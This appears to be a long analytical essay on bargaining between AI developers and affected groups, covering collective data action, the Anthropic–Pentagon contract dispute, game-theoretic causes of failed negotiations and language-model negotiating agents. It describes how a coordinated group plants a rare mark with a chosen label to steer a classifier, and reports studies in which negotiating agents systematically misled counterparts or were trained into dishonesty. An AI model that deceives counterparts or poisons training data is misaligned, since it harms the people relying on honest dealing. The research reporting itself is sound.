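If a lawsuit has a one-in-four chance of leaving the developer 20 worse off, the expected loss is 5. This affects the bargain in the same way as the certain loss of 5 in the table, because the utilities already reflect the developer's attitude to risk. When American regulators stopped bringing disparate-impact claims, they lowered the probability of such a loss for lenders and weakened the bargaining position of all applicants, including those who had never heard of the doctrine.

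Employees can strike, and the law requires some employers to bargain with unions. AI laboratory staff might have unusual leverage because they are hard to replace, but *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) points out that there has been little research on these workers' potential for collective action.

A legal right to veto deployment is the strongest of these. It leaves the developer at 0 if there is no agreement, just as a loss of 10 would, and the holder doesn't need to organise a boycott or win a case. Its value depends on what stays in place after a veto. If a lender already uses a model with a gap of 0.15, applicants who can veto only its updates would keep that gap every time they refused one.

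### Steering a model through its training data

People can also hold a data strike, withholding the data that a developer needs, or they can change that data together so that the model learns what they want. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large a group has to be for coordinated changes to succeed.

In one model, a firm trains a classifier on one data point per person, and a fraction of the people form a collective. Each member adds a rare mark to their data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and attaches the label the collective wants. The classifier learns to associate the mark with the label. The collective's success is the probability that the trained classifier gives a randomly chosen person that label once they add the mark to their data.

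If the firm chooses the best possible classifier for the data it sees, the success rate is at least

1 − ((1 − a)/a) × Δ × ξ.

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark, and Δ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the mark is associated with some other label in ordinary data. In the worst case, where Δ = 1, a collective of 1% of the population succeeds at least 90% of the time if one ordinary data point in 1,000 carries the mark. If one in 20 carries it, the same guarantee requires a third of the population, because the collective has to outweigh everyone who uses the mark for other reasons.

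Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tagged each résumé with ten computing skills. Over more than 2,000 training runs, members who could change both their text and their labels achieved near-perfect success with fewer than 100 altered résumés. Members who could change only the text needed a few hundred. Where they put the mark in the résumé hardly mattered, as long as nobody else used the same mark. Models were easier to steer when they were better trained, and also when the researchers had scrambled some of the labels in the training data, since the patterns competing with the mark were then weaker.

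The result doesn't transfer easily to lending. Past borrowers who repaid could add a harmless mark to their applications, and a model might learn to treat it as a sign of repayment. But rejected applicants leave no repayment record, so the people with the most reason to object have the least useful data. Lenders also check what applicants write, and a false entry can be a crime. Even a successful campaign could get loans for people who later default. Hardt and colleagues also analysed a collective that tries to make a classifier ignore a piece of information. This is closer to what a fairness campaign would want, although a model that ignores one variable can still produce a large gap between groups through other variables.

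Platforms that depend on workers or artists are a better fit. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of how predictions change the behaviour they predict, describes research on strategies to get lesser-known musicians more exposure on streaming services and to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms. In both cases, participants keep supplying the data the platform learns from.

Real campaigns tend to be fragmented, and the groups can get in one another's way. In the text-classification and recommendation experiments of *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that succeeded nearly 100% of the time on its own could drop to nearly 25% when a second group was active. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) developed a theory for any number of groups, in which the results depend on their sizes and how closely their aims align. *A Statistical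 Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derived guarantees that a group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing, which helps an organiser who has to tell members whether joining is worth the trouble.

Free-riding is an older problem. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) notes, in reviewing earlier research, that everyone who benefits from a changed model would prefer that others did the work of changing it. The paper examines collective action under differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model. This protects individuals but also reduces each member's influence in a collective, so a developer could weaken a campaign by adopting a privacy measure that most people would welcome.

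A developer can also decide not to train on the group's data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) notes that most of the field assumes the developer will train on it, and adds that a firm can train its model to resist a publicly known tactic or wait for a newer model that happens to resist it. The paper proposes that users instead pool their queries to a finished model to find small changes to their inputs that correct harmful outputs. This might get them better results, but a developer can respond to it too.

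### Bargaining over data

In most of these studies, a group changes the model on its own, and neither side makes an offer. The group could also use this ability to negotiate, agreeing to supply accurate data if the developer agrees to a stricter fairness limit.

*Collective Data Bargaining for Fairness in Health Time Series AI*, a study presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, uses the language of negotiation for something closer to the first case. The researchers first measured a model's bias with 95% confidence intervals, then had a simulated community contribute coordinated data while they tracked the model's tipping point, and finally repeated the test against defences a developer might use. The coordinated contributions reduced measured gender bias by 31 percentage points without making the model less useful.

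That is a large effect, but it was measured as gender bias in predictions about medical professions, a stand-in for fairness in health care more broadly. A model that no longer predicts that nurses are women may still misread women's heart-rate records. The abstract also doesn't give the names of the defences, the number of contributors or the starting level of bias, which matters because a fall from 35 points to 4 would mean something quite different from a fall from 90 to 59. The result shows what a coordinated group might be able to do to a model, but no developer took part, so it doesn't show what a developer would concede to stop the group.

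*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) describes a literal negotiation, in which journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users would pool the rights to their information and appoint trusted intermediaries to deal with AI companies. The terms could include payment, reporting requirements and limits on what the company may build with the data. The paper argues that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and whoever can gather and process the most of it captures most of the value. One person's data is also worth so little to a developer that refusing to supply it is no threat, but a large enough group can credibly threaten to withhold its data.

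An alliance of independent producers faces two obstacles in bargaining with AI developers. Competition law may treat it as a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to issue guidance or exemptions. The alliance also has to be able to withhold its data, so they urge producers to publish and license their work in ways that stop companies from taking it without negotiating. A developer that has already copied everything it needs loses little if the talks fail. An alliance could still give news publishers leverage, because they produce new material every day. It would do less for people who are affected by a system but supply nothing its developer wants.

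### Two firms at the table

Companies routinely bargain with each other. A general-purpose model usually reaches the public through a second firm that adapts it, for instance to read medical notes or screen loan applications. *Fine-tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models the deal between the original developer (the "generalist") and the firm that adapts the model (the "specialist").

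The two firms first negotiate how to split the revenue. If they can't agree, both get 0. If they do agree, the generalist decides how much to invest in the model, and then the specialist decides how much to invest in adapting it. Better performance brings in more revenue, but further improvement gets steadily more expensive.

The split determines more than who gets the money, because each firm invests according to the share it expects to keep. Suppose revenue equals the total improvement, x from the generalist plus y from the specialist, at costs of 2x² and y². A generalist with share g invests until the last unit of improvement costs as much as it brings in, so x = g/4. By the same reasoning y = (1 − g)/2. Different splits then give these results:

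| Generalist's share | Final performance | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.000 |
| 67% | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 38% (Nash's rule) | 0.406 | 0.135 | 0.156 |
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.250 |

A generalist that could dictate the terms would still take only two thirds of the revenue. If it took all of it, the specialist would have no reason to improve anything, and the generalist would earn less. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which profits from letting outside developers sell apps for the iPhone.

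The specialist's ability to walk away also protects it. Even if improving the model is so expensive that the specialist adds almost nothing, under Nash's rule it gets a quarter of the revenue, because neither firm earns anything without the other. When there are many specialists, each has less leverage, because the generalist can still sell through the others. Laufer and colleagues find that each specialist then either improves the model, sells it unimproved or stays out.

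The people affected by the product can't make offers or block a deal in this game. Laufer and colleagues note that a broader measure of social welfare would have to include these outside stakeholders, alongside producers and consumers. An approval gap matters to the two firms only if it affects revenue or costs. If the most profitable lending model had a gap of 0.20, the firms could bargain with perfect goodwill and still agree to sell it.

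### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Developers aren't always the stronger side. In its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, Anthropic was negotiating deployment terms with one of the most powerful customers in the world.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

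That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

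The Pentagon argued that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. This is a serious argument because elected officials answer for military decisions, and a commander needs to know whether a tool will be available before relying on it.

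Up to this point, each side had the fallback of an ordinary customer and supplier. The Pentagon could use another company's model, and Anthropic would lose the contract. Hegseth then changed Anthropic's fallback by threatening that, if it didn't agree by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government and from the department's other partners. Or the department might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. As the court later noted, the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

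Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Its refusal suggests that it valued the two limits very highly, or that it expected the courts to remove much of the threatened loss.

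The courts have disagreed. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. The government had argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic because of the company's increasingly hostile conduct in the press. The judge found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract right after imposing the sanctions. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

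A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), two of the three judges held that the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. They also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of supply-chain risk the law allows the government to blacklist. The California ruling remained in effect.

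On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

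Employees of OpenAI and Google, former military officers, civil-liberties groups and others tried to influence the outcome by filing supporting briefs, according to the court's docket. The Americans whom the military might watch were not a party to the talks. Anthropic's refusal may have protected them, but Anthropic chose which limits to defend, and it could have traded away those two limits as it did most of the others.

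### Is a bargain based on threats fair?

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite described a trumpeter and a pianist who live on either side of a thin wall and are free to play at the same hour each evening. Each would most like to play alone. The trumpeter would rather they both play at once than have silence, while the pianist would rather have silence. Braithwaite used bargaining theory to divide the evenings and gave the trumpeter more of them, because failing to agree would hurt him less.

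John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that dividing things according to "threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. In his view, a just division has to rest on facts about people that don't depend on their social position or their ability to intimidate others. The lending table illustrates the problem, because the applicants' needs are the same in every row but their share ranges from 0 to 6.67 depending on how much damage they can do.

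One response is to keep bargaining but have the law limit the gap, say to 0.10. A developer that goes ahead alone then gets 7.07 and the applicants get 5, even if the applicants have no leverage. If the applicants can still impose a loss of 5 on the developer, the disagreement point is (2.07, 5), and Nash's rule gives a gap of 0.047 instead of 0.118. The limit therefore improves the agreement for the applicants even when the parties settle well below it. It works only if someone enforces it, and the developer can try to weaken it through politics. Vincent and colleagues doubt that conventional regulation will be enough, partly because AI companies have so much political influence.

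The law can also restrict the threats themselves. The California judge accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic, but not that it could punish the company across the economy for criticising the government. A customer who stops buying withdraws only its own business, but one who also orders others to stop makes the supplier worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. Many people would count only the second as coercion, though the line is hard to draw when a supplier has come to depend on a single customer.

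The parties, or an arbitrator, could instead replace the real disagreement point with a fair one. Rawls's own proposal was more radical, since people would choose principles without knowing their place in society, and so without knowing what threats they could make. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), kept the bargaining but first removed the gains from coercion. Under his rule, nobody may start from a position they reached by making others worse off, unless they did so only to avoid becoming worse off themselves. He argued that people have no good reason to keep an agreement whose terms reflect force the other side has since given up. His example was slaves whose masters free them in return for continued service, and who would have little reason to go on serving once free.

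For two parties, Gauthier's bargaining rule gives the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. A lender can't lend without borrowers, so if the starting point is no dealings, both sides begin at 0 and the permitted gap is 0.076. This starting point excludes the developer's power to launch alone and any campaign of sabotage by the applicants. But the developer could reply that it needs only willing borrowers, not the agreement of everyone who applies, and Gauthier's principle doesn't obviously settle which starting point is right. His approach also offers little to people who have nothing to contribute to a bargain, as he recognised.

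Ken Binmore, an economist who defended a different bargaining theory in *Game Theory and the Social Contract*, thought it a mistake to leave power out of the theory. No outside authority makes a whole society keep its agreements, so a social contract lasts only if people have reason to follow it, given what everyone else does. Many arrangements could last, and shared ideas of fairness help people settle on one. Reform has to start from the existing balance of power, since those who would lose from a change can refuse to cooperate.

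This is a strong argument about which agreements will survive, but it gives people without leverage no reason to regard the result as just. It also implies that they may achieve little by telling a developer that 0.067 would be fairer than 0.20, unless a court, a large client or enough of the applicants can make 0.20 expensive for the developer.

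## Why negotiations fail when both sides could gain

Two sides with leverage can end up in a lawsuit or a boycott that leaves both worse off than a deal they could have signed beforehand. The political scientist James Fearon examined the same puzzle in wars in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). In his example, two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. The more a fight costs, the more such deals there are.

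Fearon asked why rational leaders would fail to reach any of the deals that both sides would prefer to war, and he gave three possible reasons. One side may know something the other doesn't and have reason to misstate it. The parties may be unable to bind themselves to a deal they both want. Or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide, which he found the least convincing explanation. He set aside leaders who are irrational or who leave others to bear the burden of war, but disputes over AI have their equivalents. For example, a campaign's organisers or a company's lawyers may benefit from a long fight that members and shareholders pay for.

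### What the developer knows and the residents don't

Suppose the residents with the new heating-control system want a stricter limit on how far it may lower the temperature at peak hours. The limit is worth 10 to them, and they are willing to compensate the developer for accepting it. The limit would cost the developer either 2 or 8. The developer knows which, but the residents know only that there is a 70% chance of 2 and a 30% chance of 8. They can make one final offer.

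If the residents offer 2, the developer accepts only when its cost is 2 (assuming it says yes when it breaks even). The residents then gain 8 with a probability of 0.7, or 5.6 on average. If they offer 8, the developer always accepts and the residents gain 2. So they offer 2, and the talks fail 30% of the time, although a deal would have created a gain of 2 each time. The low offer gives them a higher average gain whenever the chance of a low cost is above 25%.

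*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, because a more generous offer is more likely to succeed but leaves less for the side that makes it. By the theory's standards, the residents are neither foolish nor greedy, since they are doing the best they can with what they know.

The residents could not learn what the limit would cost the developer by asking. A developer with a cost of 2 would gain 6 by persuading them that it was 8, so it would give the same answer as a developer whose cost really was 8. Fearon's example is July 1914, when Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because the German foreign secretary already believed there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

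A claim is more believable if the party making it would lose too much by faking it. For example, a developer could withdraw its system from one district, which it would be less willing to do if it stood to lose only 2 from the limit. Fearon points out that such signals tend to work because they risk the breakdown that everyone wants to avoid.

Disclosure is cheaper. If an auditor could verify the developer's cost, the residents would offer exactly that amount and the talks would always succeed. The residents' average gain would rise from 5.6 to 6.2, so they should be willing to pay up to 0.6 for the audit. The developer, however, would gain nothing, because the offer would only cover its cost. If the residents instead promised 8.5 to any developer that proved its cost was 8, a high-cost developer would have a reason to do so. The residents could then infer that a developer that stayed silent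 had a cost of 2, and they would still gain 6.05 on average.

Some information loses its value once the other side has it. Before their war in 1904, Japan could not show Russia how it planned to win without making victory less likely. A developer may have an equally good reason not to publish the details of a fraud detector. If so, having an auditor report only the cost of a stricter setting would be more useful than publishing everything.

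### A limit on every procedure

The residents' problem has an easy solution if an outsider can set the price. At a price of 9, both sides gain whatever the developer's cost is. This works because everyone knows that the limit is worth more to the residents than it could possibly cost the developer. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can always succeed when the parties lack that assurance. Their theorem has several conditions:

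- A buyer and a seller, both risk-neutral, negotiate over the price of one indivisible item.
- Each knows only their own value for it. The two values are independent, and each could lie anywhere in a certain range.
- The ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not create a gain.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no set of rules can produce a trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, this is because rules that give both sides reason to report their values truthfully have to reward them for what they know, and the gains from trade are too small to pay for both rewards.

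Suppose the residents' value for the limit and the developer's cost are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The best procedure produces a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 0.25. In one such procedure, both sides name a price at the same time and settle on the midpoint if the residents' price is higher. If the limit is worth 0.6 to the residents and costs the developer 0.4, the residents strategically offer 0.48 and the developer asks for 0.52, so the talks fail.

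By my calculation, this procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the total gain, because the deals it misses are the least valuable. For every worthwhile deal to go through, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 per negotiation, which is as much as the two sides would gain on average if every such deal succeeded.

An audit could help even if it revealed only a range for the developer's cost. If it showed that the cost was below 0.3, and everyone knew that the residents' value was above 0.4, both sides would always gain from a deal at a fixed price of 0.35. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) stresses that the theorem applies when gains are uncertain.

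Another of the conditions often doesn't hold for AI parameters, because people can adjust them by degrees. According to a textbook chapter, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, the economist Preston McAfee showed in 1991 that the result can fail when quantities are continuous. In the heating case, suppose half of the proposed tightening would be worth 6 to the residents and would cost a low-cost developer 0.5 and a high-cost one 1. The residents could offer to pay 1 for half the tightening or 2.5 for all of it. A high-cost developer would choose half. A low-cost developer would make 0.5 either way, so it could choose all of it. The talks would never fail, and the residents would gain 6.75 on average instead of 5.6.

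The menu works because the first half of the change costs little even for a high-cost developer. If half the change brought half the benefit at half the cost, the residents would do better with their original offer of 2.

### Deals that nobody can rely on

Negotiations can fail even when both sides have full information, if one side will later have reason to break the deal. Fearon's main example is a preventive war, in which a declining state attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Both states may understand each other perfectly and prefer a lasting compromise, but the rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength.

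A community's bargaining power may well be greatest just before a system launches. Suppose the loan applicants can veto the launch but have no power afterwards. Under Nash's rule, the parties would agree on an approval gap of 0.067, worth 5.77 to the developer and 6.67 to the applicants. But after the launch the developer could raise the gap to 0.20, which would leave the applicants with 0, the same as a veto. If supporting the launch has any downside for them, they should block it. Even a developer that sincerely intends to keep the agreement then loses the 5.77, because it can't bind itself to do so.

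Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. Similarly, a developer could make its promise credible by, among other options, giving the applicants a right to suspend the model after launch. An advocacy group may also be unable to make a credible promise. A developer may refuse to settle with the group if it, or another one like it, can resume the campaign next year.

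Issues that look indivisible are often commitment problems too. A deal could divide even a yes-or-no issue, such as whether a city uses live facial recognition, by limiting the system to certain places, giving it an expiry date, or adding concessions on something else. Fearon mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that when both sides lose something by fighting, some agreement that both prefer to fighting exists even if the issue really is indivisible. The difficulty is that the side that does badly under the agreement may refuse to comply. Powell's argument seems right for most deployment disputes, although an organisation that has told its members that surveillance is wrong may be unable to accept money in exchange for allowing it.

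### When both sides are sincere

Powell doubts that private information explains long conflicts, since the parties learn a lot about each other as a conflict goes on. Upstart and its monitor still disagreed about accuracy after more than three years, partly because they favoured different standards, and more data might not have settled the disagreement.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of failure in simple games between AI agents. In one, two players repeatedly choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert, and they get nothing if they choose differently. Suppose Bach gives them 4 and 1, while Stravinsky gives each of them 2. Bach has the higher total, and Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin to pick the concert maximises the product of their average gains, as Nash's rule requires.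 All three choices are defensible, but players who follow different principles will often end up at different concerts.

In the other new game, a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. They can take some coins only by moving onto them together. Always cooperating in this way gives the highest total payoff but favours one player. A more equal arrangement lets the disadvantaged player take some coins alone without retaliation. The comparison games are a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an older coin game, both of which have one obvious way to cooperate.

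The team trained agents with two learning algorithms. One, LOLA, takes into account how its own behaviour affects what the other player learns. The other is a version of tit-for-tat. It learns the joint behaviour that maximises a chosen measure of welfare, such as the total or one that penalises inequality, and punishes a partner who departs from that behaviour.

The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. In the two comparison games, they generally cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they pursued the same measure of welfare, and much worse if they pursued different ones. In the grid game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook behavior that followed a different standard of fairness for cheating and punished it.

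A norm-adaptive agent, which can follow different norms in different circumstances, avoids some of these failures. Stastny and colleagues built one with a list of acceptable welfare measures. When its partner seems to be following a different measure, the agent picks again at random from its list, and it punishes only behaviour that looks like real cheating. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no measure in common.

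Flexible agents are still easy to exploit. If an agent accepts two measures, its partner can make it use the second by accepting only that one. Negotiating was also easier in the experiments than in most real disputes, because the agents knew each other's rewards and chose from a short list that the researchers had written.

People who use different measures of fairness can make the same mistake as the agents in the grid game. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 applicants in one group would repay a loan and 600 of the 1,000 in another would, and a model approves exactly those people. A lender that compares approval rates among people who would repay finds no gap, while an advocate who compares overall approval rates finds that the second group's rate is 75% of the first's. Each may think the other is acting in bad faith and respond by suing or cutting off access to data.

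The two sides could each give a mediator a list of the measures they can accept, and the mediator could choose at random from those on both lists. But suppose each side values a deal on its own measure at 3, a deal on the other's measure at 1 and no deal at 0. If the other side has a probability q of listing both measures, a party gets 3q on average by listing only its own and 1 + q by listing both. Listing only its own is better whenever q is above one half, so a side known for being flexible gives the other a reason to list only its own measure. If each side lists both measures half the time, the talks fail in a quarter of cases.

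Agreeing early on how to bargain may help. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that AI developers should find it easier to agree on how their future systems will bargain than the systems themselves would, because the developers are less able to foresee whom each arrangement will favour. By the same logic, a lender and an advocacy group should choose their fairness measure before anyone has tested the model with it. Torges also warns that parties can disagree about how to settle their disagreement, and then about how to settle that one, so eventually somebody has to give way even though no further principle requires it.

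### Commitments made before the talks

Parties often limit their own options before they meet, for instance when a company promises investors a launch date or a campaign pledges to accept nothing short of a ban. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) proposes a model centred on such commitments. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems.

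The model has two phases, and the first ends when each of two AI agents knows the complete bargaining procedure the other has committed to. In the first phase, an agent can commit to constraints on its procedure, open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. Its procedure can be conditional. For example, the agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half.

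Once the agents have locked in their demands, they report them and say what they will do if talks fail. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If one demands 50% and the other 70%, both turn to their fallbacks, which may include conflict. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents predict each other correctly, so two very capable agents can still commit to incompatible demands. This could easily happen if each needed time to verify what the other had done.

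The model fits a company and a community in some ways but not in others:

| Assumption in the model | A developer and a community |
|---|---|
| Parties can commit before talks begin | Realistic, as with public pledges and mandates from members |
| They may misjudge each other's commitments | Realistic |
| Their commitments are fully credible | Sometimes, if a court would enforce them |
| Neither has private information | Rarely true, since the developer knows its own costs |
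| Only two parties interact | Rarely true, since client firms, regulators and other groups also matter |

DiGiovanni acknowledges that AI agents will also have private information and imperfect commitments, but doesn't expect this to change which remedies are most promising. That view is harder to accept for talks between a lender and its applicants, which may fail mainly because the lender knows more.

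### Making failure less costly

One of those remedies is a safe Pareto improvement, which DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) defines as a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The formal definition requires that nobody end up worse off. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or predict how the talks will go. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) suggests using the idea to compare procedures, since one procedure may be better for everyone than another even when nobody can say how people would behave under either.

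Fearon's two states could equally be a developer and an advocacy group with $100 at stake in court. They could make the demands they would have made anyway but agree to draw lots if those demands clash, with the odds a court would have given them. Each then gets $50 on average from failed talks, instead of $30 after legal costs. If their demands are compatible, nothing changes. DiGiovanni's version for AI agents replaces a real war with a simulated one whose result both sides honour.

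A second version gives an AI agent's successor a surrogate goal that it cares about slightly more than the original one, so anyone who wants to threaten the successor will threaten the surrogate goal. Carrying out that threat doesn't harm the agent's original interests. Residents can't decide to care about a substitute for warm homes, so this version has no obvious use for them.

Both versions depend on the parties bargaining as if failure were still expensive. Suppose talks fail 30% of the time and each failure costs each side $20, for an average of $6 per side in each negotiation. A new arbitration scheme reduces the cost of failure to $8, but the parties become so stubborn that all talks fail, which raises the average cost to $8.

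Making conflict less damaging can also hurt the weaker side. Under Nash's rule, applicants who could impose a loss of 5 on the lender got a gap of 0.118. If a gentler procedure reduced that loss to 1, the gap would widen to 0.181. A developer might reasonably call private arbitration a saving for everyone while benefiting mainly because its opponents lose their best threat. I think this is the most serious problem with applying the idea to companies and communities.

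DiGiovanni proposes that each AI agent join the scheme only if the other's demands are the same as they would have been without it. The agents might be able to check this by inspecting each other's programs, but nobody can inspect what a company's board would have demanded without such a scheme. A mediator could partly solve this by collecting sealed demands before suggesting the cheaper procedure, although this would stop working once people came to expect it.

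Agents also need their own reasons to adopt such a scheme. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes conditions under which each agent would prefer to do so and would end up no worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. The result assumes that the agents choose their strategies independently, expect no punishment for adopting the scheme, and can verify how the other's program would have responded to different strategies. In the research agenda, DiGiovanni lists these assumptions as ones to relax or understand better, and says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

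### Sending a language model to negotiate

A developer or a residents' group could delegate its talks to AI agents, which would bring real negotiations closer to these bargaining models. Current language models reach agreement readily, but the agreements aren't always good for the people they represent. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), five leading models played 15,000 negotiations in which each side had a private limit on the price. They sometimes accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal, and failed to walk away when no beneficial deal existed.

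*Who Should Know What?* (2026) gives examples of agents accepting a bad deal and refusing a good one. In one negotiation, a buyer run by Claude Sonnet 5 agreed to pay 55 for something worth 41.4 to it, and only an automatic safeguard blocked the trade. In another, a Claude seller with a cost of 22.4 rejected a final offer of 26 from a GPT-5.1 buyer that valued the item at 26.6, though both would have gained from the trade. The seller had earlier decided to push for more because the buyer was already raising its offers, much as the residents gamble that the developer's costs are low.

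Delay can reduce what both sides gain even when they reach a deal. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) closed 98% to 99% of their deals and captured about 95% of the available value. But they took about three rounds, and only about two thirds of the value remained after subtracting what was lost to delay. More capable models created more value and were better at avoiding deals that hurt their own side. A community with a weaker model than the developer's may therefore be more likely to accept a deal that hurts it.

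In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the better-informed agents systematically misled their counterparts, who were mildly credulous, but this did not get them better deals. Training a small model on its bargaining results made it negotiate better but less honestly. When the researchers trained both sides together, the agents became aggressive, the outcomes favoured sellers, and the two sides gained less in total than before training.

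A group that tells its agent all its priorities may get a worse deal than it expects. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the result. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual moves look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient.

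Models may also wrongly predict how people will respond to an offer. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared models before and after training to be helpful and acceptable to users. The untuned version was better at predicting people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons, which drew on about 10,000 human decisions in multi-round games. The tuned models did better on one-off games, where people behave more as theory recommends. A developer that used an ordinary chatbot to forecast residents' reactions could therefore underestimate how readily they would retaliate after a few insulting offers.

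For now, it seems sensible to let models draft and compare proposals while people decide what to accept. A group that delegates the decision should at least use software to enforce a minimum that the agent can't override, like the safeguard that blocked the purchase at 55.

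## When trust in a developer is warranted, and how promises are checked

After a developer accepts a fairness limit, the people its systems affect still have to decide how far to rely on the developer. Trust here means being willing to depend on someone who could gain by letting you down. Whether it is sensible to trust a developer depends on how likely the developer is to keep its word, which depends largely on what happens if it doesn't.

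### When relying on a promise pays

A lender asks an applicant for her bank records and promises to use them only to look for reasons to approve her. If it keeps the promise, sharing the records is worth 2 to her. If it also searches them for reasons to charge her more, she loses 6. Keeping them private leaves her at 0. If p is the chance that the lender keeps its word, sharing is worth 2p − 6(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.75. In general, if reliance gains b when the promise is kept and loses h when it is broken, it pays when

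p > h/(b + h).

The threshold falls if the alternative is bad. Suppose nobody will lend to her without the records, and going without a loan leaves her 2 worse off. She should then share them whenever p is above 0.5. A developer therefore can't cite its many users as proof that people trust it, since some may have no better option.

The lender saves s = 3 by breaking the promise and loses f = 10 if someone catches it, so cheating is worth 3 − 10q on average when the chance of detection is q. It keeps its word if q is at least s/f, or 0.3. A penalty of 30 would lower the necessary chance to 0.1 and reduce spending on checks, but a firm with assets of 10 can't lose 30. Delay also weakens the penalty. If the penalty arrives three years later and the firm values each year's money at 80% of the previous year's, a loss of 10 counts as about 5.1, and q has to be nearly 0.6.

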